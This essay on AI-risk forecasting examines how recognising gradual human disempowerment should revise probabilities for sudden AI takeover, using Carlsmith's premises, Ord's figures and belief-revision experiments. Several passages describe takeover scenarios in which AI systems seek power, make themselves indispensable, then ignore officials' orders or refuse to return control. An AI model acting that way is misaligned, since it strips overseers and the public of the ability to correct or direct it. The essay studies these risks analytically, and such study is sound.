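Forecasters before 2025 rarely specified whether their estimates included gradual disempowerment, and the usual labels vary in scope. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed how researchers, companies and governments use "loss of control" and found that it typically refers to takeover by capable, misaligned AI. Most of the definitions it collected concern control over the AI system itself, for example situations in which human oversight fails to constrain it. Under those definitions, a future in which every system obeys its operator but people still lose their influence would not count as loss of control. For a forecaster who used the term this way, gradual disempowerment was an expansion of the possibilities under consideration.

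Chin and colleagues think this definition is too narrow. They point out that a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook will still go hungry. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that people can lose it without AI gaining it, because disruption by AI may be enough. Gradual disempowerment easily fits this definition, so for a forecaster who already had the definition in mind, the paper refined "loss of control" and should not have changed the credence given to that entry.

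But the wide definition is too wide for a list of catastrophes. Chin and colleagues say that control comes in degrees, that one group can have it while another has lost it, and that the potential for some loss of control has existed for a long time. Anyone who gave "loss of control" a probability of 0.10 must have meant something more severe, presumably a permanent loss by humanity as a whole. A definition from July 2026 is also poor evidence of what someone meant in 2022. If the term usually meant takeover, as the survey found, then takeover is the best guess for an old forecast that gives no definition.

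*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) had already listed "sudden loss of control", also known as AI takeover, and "gradual loss of control" as two of six catastrophic risks. In the sudden version, one very capable system causes the disaster by a fairly direct route. In the gradual version, many agents interact, no single event defines the loss, and nobody intends it. Chin suggests preventing sudden loss of control by halting the development of dangerous systems. For gradual loss of control, he mainly suggests managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's economic needs, because people want the systems involved. These differences in cause and remedy suggest that the two should be counted as separate risks.

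Chin's gradual category contains two scenarios. He defines it as Kasirzadeh would, with small disruptions weakening society until a critical event. His precedent is the Flash Crash of 2010, when, after years of growth in automated trading, US share prices collapsed and recovered in less than half an hour. But the pathway he maps in detail comes from Kulveit and colleagues, who describe people losing their jobs to AI and no longer being able to afford what they need to live. Someone who adopted this category would still have to decide which scenario their credence was about.

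The term "permanent disempowerment" raises a different problem because it describes an outcome without specifying its cause. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define it as humanity permanently losing meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, along with any realistic way to restore that influence, even if people survive and prosper. They treat the causes separately, including misaligned autonomous systems, human misuse, failures within organisations and competitive pressure to deploy AI. They say explicitly that delegation can lead to permanent disempowerment without an acute disaster if people lose every realistic way to regain influence. Delegation alone is not enough, since people may still be able to change the arrangement.

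If someone's list of AI risks consisted of outcomes such as permanent disempowerment, gradual disempowerment can only refine an outcome already on the list. But the outcomes on such a list can overlap, which makes their probabilities hard to add up, as Sienicki and Sienicki note about their own three (extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment). Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction, so the same future might be counted twice.

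### Speed and power-seeking

The contrast between "sudden" and "gradual" also hides a second difference, which is whether AI systems seek power. The two can come apart:

| | AI systems seek power | No AI system needs to seek power |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Sudden takeover | Automated weapons start a war over a false alarm |
| Slow | Officials find that automated institutions no longer obey them | Gradual disempowerment |

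Critch's 2021 essay describes a war in which two countries set their systems to retaliate automatically with overwhelming force, and one system malfunctions. He uses this war and a version of the production web that unfolds in about two years to argue that people should pay less attention to how fast events move and more to the pressures that produce them.

The case at the bottom left comes from the second half of Christiano's essay, which is about AI systems that try to expand their own influence. He expects them to make themselves useful until people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation, and then to stop cooperating. This could happen with or without an obvious catastrophe. For example, military leaders might issue an order one day, find it ignored, and discover that every means of responding depends on the same kind of system.

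Forecasters who defined AI takeover as a fast event left out slow power-seeking by AI systems, while those who defined takeover by power-seeking included it and would count it twice if they also put it under gradual disempowerment. Defining takeover by power-seeking seems more useful for estimating risk, because slow and fast power-seeking share a cause, and work on making AI systems trustworthy would reduce both.

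### An overall judgement and a chain of premises

Two well-known estimates show how much this matters, though both are several years old and more useful as examples of method than as current forecasts. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years at about 1 in 10. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a report on power-seeking AI that put the risk at about 5 per cent by 2070. He raised this to more than 10 per cent in a May 2022 note. Jedlička lists both among the conventional accounts in which AI systems rapidly seize control. This isn't quite right about either, though it is how people usually cite them.

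Ord explained in an interview that he saw about an even chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 1 in 5 chance that humanity would not come through that transition in charge of its future. Multiplying these gives his figure, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The second judgement covers the transition as a whole and does not depend on a list of the ways it could go wrong, so it includes humanity losing its influence slowly. On this reading, gradual disempowerment is a refinement of Ord's 1 in 10 and should not change the figure.

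Ord's entry, however, is for "unaligned" AI, which suggests a narrower scope, and his account of how the catastrophe might happen centres on a system that resists human attempts to control it. If the 1 in 10 covers only such systems, slow disempowerment by obedient ones belongs elsewhere in his list. He also gives about 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks of human origin and 1 in 50 for other known ones. Together these are close to a catch-all, and they would cover a small credence in gradual disempowerment without changing his total. The running example's 0.05 exceeds the 1 in 30, which also had to cover every unforeseen danger unrelated to AI.

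Carlsmith broke his estimate into six premises and gave each a credence that assumes the earlier ones are true. The last column below, calculated from his figures, shows the credence that each premise is the first to fail.

| Premise (by 2070) | Credence given the earlier premises | Credence that the chain ends here |
|---|---|---|
| People can feasibly build capable AI systems that plan and understand their strategic situation | 0.65 | 0.350 |
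| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 0.80 | 0.130 |
| Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive-looking ones that don't | 0.40 | 0.312 |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage | 0.65 | 0.073 |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 0.40 | 0.081 |
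| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.003 |
| All six are true | | 0.051 |

None of the premises specifies how quickly humans lose control. The fifth is that power-seeking will scale up "in aggregate", which allows for many systems acting separately over many years. Christiano's scenario, in which officials' orders go unanswered after decades of automation, would satisfy all six. So Carlsmith's 5 per cent includes a slow loss of control, provided that AI systems cause it by seeking power.

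The premises exclude a loss of control without power-seeking. The fourth requires AI systems to seek power in unintended ways because of a problem with their objectives. If every system does as its operator asks, the argument fails at the third or fourth premise, even if people have little influence left by 2070. The 5 per cent estimate therefore does not cover gradual disempowerment as Kulveit and colleagues describe it.

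Gradual disempowerment also lies outside the question Carlsmith was answering. He estimated the probability of one kind of catastrophe and never claimed that the other 95 per cent was safe. A reader who adopted his figure as their whole credence in AI catastrophe added that assumption. That reader's new credence would come from the futures in which the chain broke, mainly those in the third, fourth and fifth rows, where capable systems exist and people have strong reasons to use them. The probabilities in those rows add up to about 0.466. If 1 in 10 of those futures ended in gradual disempowerment, its credence would be about 0.047, and the reader's total would almost double, from 0.051 to 0.098. The calculation gives no reason to lower any of the six original credences.

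### Rebuilding the reader's estimate

The reader in the running example could have reached 0.10 for sudden takeover in a similar way. Suppose they thought there was a 0.2 probability that people would fail to control AI systems. They expected a takeover in half of those cases and expected people to contain the problem in the other half. They separately estimated the probability of misuse or war at 0.05, and imagined it happening while AI systems did what their users wanted. They assigned the remaining probability in each branch to "no AI catastrophe."

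They then add gradual disempowerment by estimating how often it would occur in each branch. They settle on 0.04 for futures where people keep control of individual AI systems, the case Kulveit and colleagues stress, and 0.01 for futures where control fails but nobody seizes power, which is closer to the first half of Christiano's essay.

| Branch | Future | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of AI fails (0.20) | Sudden takeover | 0.10 | 0.10 |
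| | Gradual disempowerment | not considered | 0.01 |
| | No AI catastrophe | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Control of AI holds (0.80) | Misuse or war | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| | Gradual disempowerment | not considered | 0.04 |
| | No AI catastrophe | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Both | Total catastrophe credence | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The probability of takeover stays at 0.10, and the whole 0.05 comes from "no AI catastrophe". Proportional shrinkage would lower takeover to 0.095. To get there, the reader would have to reduce either the chance of losing control of AI from 0.20 to 0.19 or the share of those failures that end in takeover from 50 to 47.5 per cent. An argument about wages, voting and culture gives no obvious reason to do either, unless it is also evidence about how likely a takeover is.

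Takeover keeps its 0.10 only because the reader had decided that half of all failures would end in takeover, and had never looked closely at the other half. Splitting the estimate into branches would not have been enough. Gradual disempowerment takes 5 per cent of each branch (0.01 of 0.20 and 0.04 of 0.80). If the reader shrank everything else within each branch in proportion, they would get 0.095 for takeover, 0.0475 for misuse or war and 0.8075 for "no AI catastrophe". Reverse Bayesianism gives the same numbers for the list as a whole.

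A defender of reverse Bayesianism could object that the reader may have compared only two possibilities, takeover and containment, and found them equally likely. In that case the reader should keep the even odds, so once a third possibility takes 0.01 from the branch, takeover and containment get 0.095 each. Whether "half" was a share of all failures or a comparison between two kinds depends on how the reader arrived at it. A reader who asked what an uncontrolled AI system would do, and concluded that half of such systems would try to seize power and succeed, has estimated a share of all failures. They can keep that estimate whatever they discover about the other half.

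Another person might have begun with the same three credences but fixed the total of 0.15 first, and only then given two thirds of it to takeover and one third to misuse or war. If they keep both the total and that ratio, takeover and misuse share 0.10 once gradual disempowerment takes 0.05:

| Future | Credence before, for both people | After, built up from stages | After, with the total fixed first |
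|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.067 |
| Misuse or war | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.033 |
| Gradual disempowerment | not considered | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| No AI catastrophe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Total catastrophe credence | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Neither has made an arithmetic mistake, and nobody could have distinguished them by their original numbers. But only the second person has to defend the claim that their 0.15 already covered catastrophes, other than deliberate misuse, in which AI systems work as intended, even though they had never pictured one.

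They can check this by asking what they would have believed in 2024 if they had learned that AI systems would always do what their operators intended. The person who built the estimate from stages would have counted only misuse or war, giving 0.05 / 0.80, or about 0.06. If the second person would also have dropped to about 0.06, most of their 0.15 was about losing control of AI systems, and little of it can apply to a future in which those systems obey. If they would have stayed near 0.15 because any technology that powerful seemed dangerous in anyone's hands, their total already had room for gradual disempowerment.

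## Whether the new pathway changes the odds of sudden takeover

The person who built their estimate in stages could keep takeover at 0.10 only if an argument about wages, voting and culture has no bearing on whether AI systems will seize power. Kulveit and colleagues present their scenario as an alternative to abrupt takeover, which suggests that the argument has no such bearing. But one co-author, discussing the paper on the forum LessWrong and speaking personally, wrote that they care about gradual disempowerment partly because they think it increases takeover risk, much as races between AI developers do. The co-author added that the paper says little about this.

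The two positions are compatible. The running example classifies each future by whatever first ends human control, so a completed gradual loss excludes a later takeover. A partial loss does not, because people could still recover their influence, lose the rest slowly or lose it in a takeover. A reader who recognizes gradual disempowerment therefore learns of both a new outcome and a process that could be under way in any future already on the list. If that process makes takeover more or less likely, the discovery is evidentially relevant, and the reader has a reason to change the odds of takeover against "no AI catastrophe" from their starting value of 0.10 : 0.85, or 1 : 8.5.

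### Competition to deploy

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between firms and between countries to drive the gradual loss of human influence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives a similar account of eroding control and also lists a faster danger, automated AI research that outpaces its safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that an AI system with an open-ended goal such as "increase sales" has a reason to seek power, because power makes most goals easier to achieve. It adds that competition would put AI systems in influential positions whether or not their goals were safe. Even *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which doubts that the gradual route is a separate risk, accepts that competition can make misaligned AI much harder to handle.

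Recognizing gradual disempowerment raises the odds of sudden takeover only for a reader who had left competition out of their estimate. Competition was already well known in 2025, and noticing another of its consequences does not make it more likely. Carlsmith, for example, had already given 0.80 to the premise that people will have strong incentives to build and deploy the dangerous kind of AI system. Even raising that to 1 would multiply his final estimate by only 1.25, although competition could also affect his later premises, for instance by leading companies to release systems they haven't tested properly.

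Learning of gradual disempowerment can still expose an inconsistency in a reader's estimates. Suppose a reader gives it a probability of 0.05 because they think nobody will be able to slow down, but had put takeover at 0.10 on the assumption that companies would hold back dangerous systems. These views of competition are incompatible, so the reader must raise the takeover figure or lower the one for gradual disempowerment. This check is an inference from the arguments above, and none of these authors proposes it.

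### Institutions that are easier to seize

According to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, an AI system deciding whether to seek power faces a more complicated choice, since an attempt might fail. Gradual delegation makes the assumption more plausible, because a system that already runs payments, logistics and weapons would face fewer obstacles to taking over.

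Delegating work to AI also weakens the people who would resist a takeover. Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, which limits what anyone can do with an army. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says human control has helped prevent nuclear war and asks whether automated weapons would allow the same kind of disobedience. It suggests that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep humans in charge of their forces.

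Civilian institutions have a similar problem. Sienicki and Sienicki describe organisations that keep the legal authority and physical access needed to switch a system off but have no workable alternative to it. During an attempted takeover, such an organisation might hesitate for fear of cutting off its own electricity or medical supplies. Sienicki and Sienicki add that independent fallback systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and rehearsed transitions would reduce the harm from switching the system off. The strength of this link so depends on how institutions hand over their work as well as how much they hand over.

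There are two reasons to think the new pathway could instead make sudden takeover less likely, though neither comes from these works. An economy run by many unrelated AI systems may be harder for any one of them to seize than one with a single centre. And a system that is already gaining influence through ordinary business has less to gain from a risky seizure. Neither reason seems strong enough to reverse the effect. The systems might share a flaw or cooperate, and a system that expects people to reclaim their influence still has a reason to act first. Of the possible links between the two pathways, this one gives the best reason to raise the estimated odds of takeover.

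### A gradual loss that comes first

In a scenario posted in the thread *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, people retire because their labour is no longer worth much, and hand AI systems "all the keys of power" while keeping their titles. The systems are content to work for humans at first, but their values drift over years or decades until they decide to stop listening to people.

When AI systems refuse to return control that people gradually gave them, the refusal is a takeover only if people could have taken control back until then. If they had already lost that ability, the case is gradual disempowerment. A reader who had loosely counted such cases as takeovers should now reclassify some of them, which lowers the probability of takeover. This follows from counting each possible future only once, though no published work appears to draw the conclusion.

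How much gradual disempowerment lowers the odds of sudden takeover depends on timing. If the more dramatic disasters that Mowshowitz mentions would come first, gradual disempowerment would prevent few takeovers. But the two may not be far apart in time. Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave the gradual route a 50% probability, with 40 percentage points of that falling between 2030 and 2040.

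Suppose, for illustration, that the reader expects half of takeovers to happen late, and that in one in five of those cases people would already have lost control gradually. Then a probability of 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01 moves from takeover to gradual disempowerment. If the other 0.04 comes from "no AI catastrophe", the probability of takeover becomes 0.09 and that of "no AI catastrophe" becomes 0.81. The odds of takeover against "no AI catastrophe" fall from 1 : 8.5 to 1 : 9.

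This calculation assumes that gradual disempowerment occurs in 10 per cent of the futures that would otherwise have ended in sudden takeover, but in only about 5 per cent of those that would otherwise have been safe. The rates differ because fierce competition would make both kinds of catastrophe more likely. A shared cause is usually a reason to raise the odds of takeover, but it also means that gradual disempowerment pre-empts more of the takeovers that would otherwise have happened.

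### Slow progress as reassurance

Someone who worried mainly about sudden takeover could take comfort from slow progress in AI, since people would have time to test each system and correct mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose its influence without any single transformative advance, which makes slow progress less reassuring. They don't discuss how their argument affects the odds of sudden takeover, but we can work it out.

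Suppose the reader thought fast and slow progress equally likely, and had put 0.09 of their 0.10 for takeover under fast progress. They now give gradual disempowerment 0.04 under slow progress and 0.01 under fast progress, and shrink everything else within each branch in proportion:

| Future | Fast, before | Slow, before | Fast, after | Slow, after | Both, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.0882 | 0.0092 | 0.0974 |
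| Misuse or war | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.0245 | 0.0230 | 0.0475 |
| Gradual disempowerment | not considered | not considered | 0.0100 | 0.0400 | 0.0500 |
| No AI catastrophe | 0.385 | 0.465 | 0.3773 | 0.4278 | 0.8051 |

Adding gradual disempowerment raises the odds of sudden takeover relative to no AI catastrophe by about 3 per cent, because most of its credence comes from futures with slow AI progress, where takeover was rare and safety common. The larger effect is on the chance of catastrophe given slow progress, which doubles from 7 to about 14 per cent. The chance given fast progress rises only from 23 to about 25 per cent.

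*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* supports keeping more of the old reassurance. It argues that when a risk develops slowly, people have time to understand it, AI systems that can help them respond and, if everyone is losing out, a very strong incentive to do so. A reader who agrees should assign the slow branch a probability below 0.04, which would also shrink the effect on the odds of takeover.

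### Raising takeover's odds by a fifth

The link through institutions could outweigh the others. Suppose the reader decides that, after proportional shrinkage, takeover's odds against "no AI catastrophe" should rise by a factor of 1.2. They multiply 0.095 by 1.2 to get 0.114, which brings the sum of the four entries to 1.019, and then divide every entry by that sum:

| Future | Before | After proportional shrinkage | After raising takeover's odds |
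|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Misuse or war | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.047 |
| Gradual disempowerment | not considered | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| No AI catastrophe | 0.85 | 0.8075 | 0.792 |
| Total catastrophe credence | 0.15 | 0.1925 | 0.208 |

The probability of takeover is now higher than it was before the reader had heard of gradual disempowerment. Raising the odds of takeover by any factor above about 1.06 has that result, because it more than cancels the shrinkage. If the odds fell by the same factor instead, the probability of takeover would end at about 0.080 and the total at about 0.18.

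The factor of 1.2 is invented, but moderate assumptions would produce it. In futures without misuse or gradual disempowerment, the original estimate gave takeover about a 10.5 per cent chance. The factor is right if half of those futures have heavily automated institutions and automation raises the chance of takeover in them to about 14.2 per cent. Someone who thinks people will automate only a few institutions, or keep alternatives that work, should use a smaller factor.

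The table raises only the odds of takeover, which is hard to justify if the reason for raising them is that institutions are automated. As Duvenaud pointed out, an automated army also helps human plotters, and such a coup counts as misuse. If the reader raises the odds of misuse or war by the same factor, the probabilities become 0.111 for takeover, 0.055 for misuse or war and 0.049 for gradual disempowerment, about 0.215 in total. Takeover is still twice as likely as misuse or war, but both are now more likely relative to "no AI catastrophe".

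### What the reader has learned

Reverse Bayesianism would not allow awareness growth alone to change the odds in any of these ways. Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* gives a test for whether the reader has also learned something. In his example, a patient knows that he has disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor tells him that C has two variants and that his tests rule out the second. The patient could not have conditionalised on this, because he had never heard of the variants.

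Piermont's solution has two steps. The patient first divides C's probability between the variants, say 1/8 each, and leaves every old probability as it was. He then conditionalises by deleting the second variant and dividing the remaining probabilities by 7/8, which gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. A is still twice as likely as B, since the news excluded no part of either, but C has become less likely relative to both. If the doctor had only told him that two variants existed, all the old probabilities would have stayed the same.

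In this model, the odds between two old possibilities can change only if the person has ruled out part of the one that became relatively less likely. A reader who raises the odds of takeover must therefore be able to name some safe futures that they no longer consider possible. Ruling out one in six of them, and no takeovers, would produce the factor of 1.2. A reader who has learned that armies are replacing soldiers with machines that can't refuse orders might be able to rule some out. But if they have only realized that automated armies would be easier to seize, they have ruled out nothing and must keep their old odds under the model. Steele and Stefánsson's surprise party example suggests that this is too strict, because a new idea can change how a person interprets facts they already knew.

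Piermont's model also fits the running example imperfectly. It assumes that the person always had some category, however coarse, that covered each new possibility, so every discovery refines an existing category. To apply the model, the reader with the original list would have to pretend that "no AI catastrophe" had included gradual disempowerment all along. The probability of takeover would then stay at 0.10 and the total probability of catastrophe would rise to 0.20, unless the reader learned something more.

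The model gives little guidance about evidence that could be true or false under every possibility on the list. Suppose the reader learns that most large institutions will depend on AI by 2050. That is compatible with takeover, misuse and safety, and none of the three guarantees it. Piermont calls learning such a fact a paradigm shift, and his rule then requires only that possibilities with zero credence stay at zero. It would let the odds change by a factor of 1.2 or 12. The test can show that a reader who changes the odds needs to explain why, but the size of the change has to come from their views about institutions, competition and timing.

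Unauthorised actions by AI agents reported in 2026 may be a good reason to raise one's credence in takeover, but doing so would be ordinary learning about a possibility people had already considered.

### Resistance and the size of the new entry

Jedlička gives reasons to question the 0.05 itself. His critique, published in August 2026, lists social processes that could slow, divert or reverse a gradual loss of control. People act on what they believe is happening, which can change the outcome. Customers who expect a bank to fail, for example, can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, if enough people come to expect disempowerment, they may organise to prevent it.

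He expects some people to become dependent on the AI industry and defend it, while others who have lost jobs or autonomy form a movement against it. He compares the second group to the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and cites the 2023 contract dispute in which American screenwriters demanded limits on AI use. He also thinks progress will differ between countries, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China's government controls companies more tightly.

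To apply the critique, a reader could split the 0.05 into two stages, such as a 25 per cent chance that people start to lose influence on a large scale and a 20 per cent chance that nothing then stops the process. If Jedlička persuades them to halve the second figure, gradual disempowerment falls to 0.025 and, under proportional shrinkage, their total falls from 0.1925 to about 0.171. The odds of takeover against "no AI catastrophe" would not change, and Jedlička himself says that AI systems might attempt a takeover whatever the public does.

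Kulveit and colleagues don't appear to have answered this critique, but their original paper anticipates parts of it. They expect automation to weaken strikes and protests, because employers can replace strikers and governments can use AI to predict unrest and stop it early. This is a serious problem for the historical comparisons, which come from a time when employers and governments needed people. Even then, as Jedlička acknowledges, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the countries where people have the least influence may end up with the most powerful economies.

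Jedlička's charge of technological determinism is less convincing. The paper proposes taxes on AI revenue, limits on AI autonomy and faster democratic processes, and its authors believe that people can still intervene. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, written before Jedlička's article, Kulveit criticised a blog post by the company Mechanize for a determinism that denies human agency, and argued that humanity could become coordinated enough to choose which technologies to develop.

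The remaining disagreement is about coordination. In the LessWrong comments on Mowshowitz's essay, a co-author of the paper said that even if everyone had a fully loyal AI representative, people might still fail to solve important collective problems. The co-author was unsure, saying it depended on whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that they will become easier, at least for the few dozen people who control the leading governments and AI companies, because those people would meet repeatedly, have truthful AI advisers and have strong reasons to avoid losing power.

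The same author guesses that, if people solve alignment, a future in which all humans lose their influence is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A tenth of the reader's original 0.15 is 0.015. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper put "something in the ballpark of" gradual disempowerment at about 40 per cent and direct takeover at about 10 per cent. The 40 per cent includes extreme concentration of power among humans, which the running example leaves out of the entry, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.015. Both are rough guesses, but they suggest that disagreement about how well people would resist affects the total more than a factor of 1.2 on takeover does.

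### Another overlooked outcome

Jedlička also names a possibility that the reader may not have considered. In a "social singularity", the expectation of an AI breakthrough causes a sudden break in social life, perhaps before any breakthrough occurs, and the reaction is strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. In the abstract for an earlier talk, *Bomb, Roller Coaster, Tree, and Mistletoe?*, Jedlička (2025) complained that models of AI progress underestimate the chance of slowdown, stasis or reversal.

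Adding a social singularity mostly refines the reader's list, because it is a process that could end in several ways. If protest leads to a lasting and peaceful halt in AI development, the outcome belongs under "no AI catastrophe", while a ruinous war belongs under misuse or war. The reaction might also fail, and takeover or gradual disempowerment could follow. The reader can divide the old entries according to whether a social singularity occurs, and the totals stay the same unless thinking about it changes their view of how likely each ending is.

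Jedlička notes that suppressing a revolt could strengthen the existing order and permanently determine a society's path. For example, a government could use the fear of AI to justify a permanent worldwide dictatorship, without relying on AI to impose it. Jedlička does not describe this as an existential catastrophe, but it could be one. It is hard to classify because it is neither a takeover nor a gradual replacement of people by AI, and it involves no war or misuse of AI. Whether it belongs under "no AI catastrophe" depends on whether an outcome caused by the fear of AI counts as caused by AI.

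A reader who decides that it counts needs a fifth entry. If they give it 0.01 and shrink the other entries in proportion, the total from the original expansion rises from 0.1925 to about 0.201. They must also reconsider whether the new entry affects the odds of takeover. A dictatorship that feared AI might ban the most dangerous systems, which would make a takeover less likely. Or it might automate its own security forces to prevent another revolt, which would make a takeover easier.

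## How people revise when a new possibility is named

No experiment appears to have measured how readers of Kulveit and colleagues changed their credences. The closest evidence comes from surveys of AI researchers and from laboratory studies in which economists added an unexpected prize to an urn or psychologists left causes off a list. All of it describes how people revise their beliefs, not how they should. People often break the ordinary rules of probability in experiments, yet few Bayesians have given up conditionalisation as a result, so they can't treat people's following reverse Bayesianism as proof that the rule is correct.

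### An urn with a surprise prize

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues knew of no earlier experiment of this kind when they published *Reverse Bayesianism: Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (2021). In their first experiment, 344 students in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190, but weren't told these proportions. Each student estimated the probability of drawing each prize, under a payment scheme in which honest answers earned the most whatever the student's attitude to risk. The experimenters then drew a ball from a second urn to reveal a new prize, and added that urn's 15 balls to the first. The new balls were worth 15 tokens each in some sessions and 375 in others. The students then estimated the probabilities of all three prizes.

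The experimenters told some students that the first urn held "two and only two prizes" and gave them no warning of a change. The others knew that new balls might be added at some point. The experimenters used both versions because an unannounced change that affected everyone's payments could have counted as deception.

The true probabilities of the old prizes fell from 0.40 and 0.60 to 0.32 and 0.48, drops of 0.08 and 0.12. The students lowered their estimates by similar amounts, 0.075 to 0.10 for the first prize and 0.11 to 0.14 for the second, depending on the group. The true ratio between the two was 0.67 before and after, and the table shows what happened to the ratio in the students' estimates.

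| Group | Students | Size of average change in ratio | Kept the ratio exactly | Bayes factor for no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, low prize | 75 | 0.007 | 23 | 14.8 |
| No warning, high prize | 75 | 0.039 | 12 | 6.6 |
| Warned, low prize | 93 | 0.016 | 23 | 9.7 |
| Warned, high prize | 100 | 0.007 | 10 | 16.4 |

Researchers usually take a Bayes factor above 3 as good evidence for the hypothesis, which here is that the average ratio did not change. Two conventional tests did detect a change in the last group, where 61 students moved the ratio one way and 29 the other, but most of the moves were tiny.

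Only 68 of the 343 students in the table kept the ratio exactly. The rest raised or lowered it slightly, and these changes largely cancelled out. The rule therefore describes the average student much better than it describes most individuals, though it is hard to keep an exact ratio in one's head while fitting in a third number. Students who scored higher on a reasoning test did no better.

In the second experiment, 174 people at the University of Warwick made 30 draws from each of four virtual urns of marbles, without knowing which colours to expect. The researchers had planned for 300 participants, but the pandemic prevented this. After every draw, participants estimated how many of the urn's 100 marbles were of each colour seen so far, and how many were of colours they had not seen. Becker and colleagues compared the ratios between known colours just before and just after a new colour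 appeared. None of the nine tests found a significant change after correction for multiple testing, though in two of them the Bayes factor was too low to clearly favour the rule that these ratios stay constant.

### Why the urns cannot test the rule as a norm

In both experiments, keeping the ratio between the original probabilities was the right answer. Becker and colleagues explain why with an urn believed to hold 50 black and 50 white marbles. Adding red marbles doesn't change the black and white ones, so those two colors must remain equally likely, however many red ones are added. Hardly anyone disputes this, and critics of reverse Bayesianism accept the same answer in other cases, including Mahtani's tenant example.

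A test modeled on her coin would be more informative. A machine could deliver a black marble half the time and otherwise draw from a bag everyone believes holds only white marbles. Participants would then discover that the bag also holds red ones. They should leave black at 0.5 and lower white, so keeping the ratio of black to white would be a mistake. Neither experiment included such a case. If people got both kinds of urn right, they would be following the structure of each problem rather than a general rule about ratios.

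In the published version of the work, *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events*, Becker and colleagues (2025) again found no systematic departure from reverse Bayesianism when the new world contained elements of the old one. When a change of regime was possible, participants eventually abandoned their old picture for a completely different one. A registered design, *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, would suit a test of such changes because people draw 40 samples from each urn, and the mix of marbles may change along the way.

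The way people overhaul their beliefs in regime-change experiments resembles Pettigrew's account, in which some discoveries make people stop trusting their old credences. But participants in these experiments also see further draws, which may not fit their old picture, so ordinary learning could explain much of the overhaul. Readers of Kulveit and colleagues have only an argument from which to decide whether their old picture still holds as part of the new one.

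### What people set aside for the unknown

Becker and colleagues also measured something like a catch-all. In the first experiment, the estimates for the two known prizes did not have to add up to 1, so a student who expected another prize could leave a gap. Of the 193 students who knew that new balls might be added, only 6 left a gap before the surprise, and 27 did afterwards. People tend to make percentages add up to 100 out of habit, which may explain part of this. Still, the result suggests that we can't assume a forecaster whose list has no "other" entry has set some probability aside for unlisted outcomes.

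When the Warwick participants had to give a number for unseen colours, they started high and lowered it as they drew. About a third still expected a new colour after the last draw. The number usually fell when a new colour appeared, as it would for someone who treats the discovery as using up part of what was unknown. Few people seem to have raised it again in a way that would push a total steadily upwards.

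The new colour's share came from the known colours as well as the reserve. In the second urn, estimates for the two known colours fell by about 12 marbles in total when the third appeared. If the estimates added up to 100 both times, the new colour and the remaining reserve together had about 12 more than the old reserve. Becker and colleagues call this an unpacking bias, after the finding that people judge a category more likely when its parts are listed. Some of the increase may be reasonable, because drawing a red marble is evidence that unseen colours were more common than people had thought. Merely reading about a possibility gives less reason for such an increase.

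In about a quarter of the comparisons (320 of 1,169), participants left all their estimates for known colours unchanged. The researchers suspect that a button for re-entering the previous numbers encouraged this. The cautious reader in the running example also left the known estimates unchanged, taking the 0.05 for gradual disempowerment entirely from "some other AI catastrophe".

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people diagrams that sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into branches, and varied which branches were included and how they were presented. If ignition faults cause a fifth of failures and a diagram omits them, the probability people assign to "other causes" should rise by 0.20. People were "quite insensitive" to what was missing, so they must have given most of the missing branches' probability to the branches still shown. Adding detail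 had small effects, but people judged a branch more important when it was split in two.

The first result suggests that a forecaster who included "other AI catastrophe" in a 2023 list of AI futures probably gave it too little credence and gave too much to the futures they could name. The second suggests that forecasters will give "sudden takeover" and "gradual takeover" more total credence than they would give "AI takeover" alone. Reverse Bayesianism forbids this increase because splitting an entry is a refinement. Pettigrew's Conservatism also forbids it.

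Whether the increase is a mistake depends on the case. Someone reminded of flat batteries may remember how often their own has gone flat, which makes the new estimate better than the old one. Or they may have assigned more probability simply because another possibility was listed. For cars, we could check the new estimate against a mechanic's records. Nobody has records of AI catastrophes, so a reader whose total rises from 0.15 to 0.20 has to check their reasons for the increase instead.

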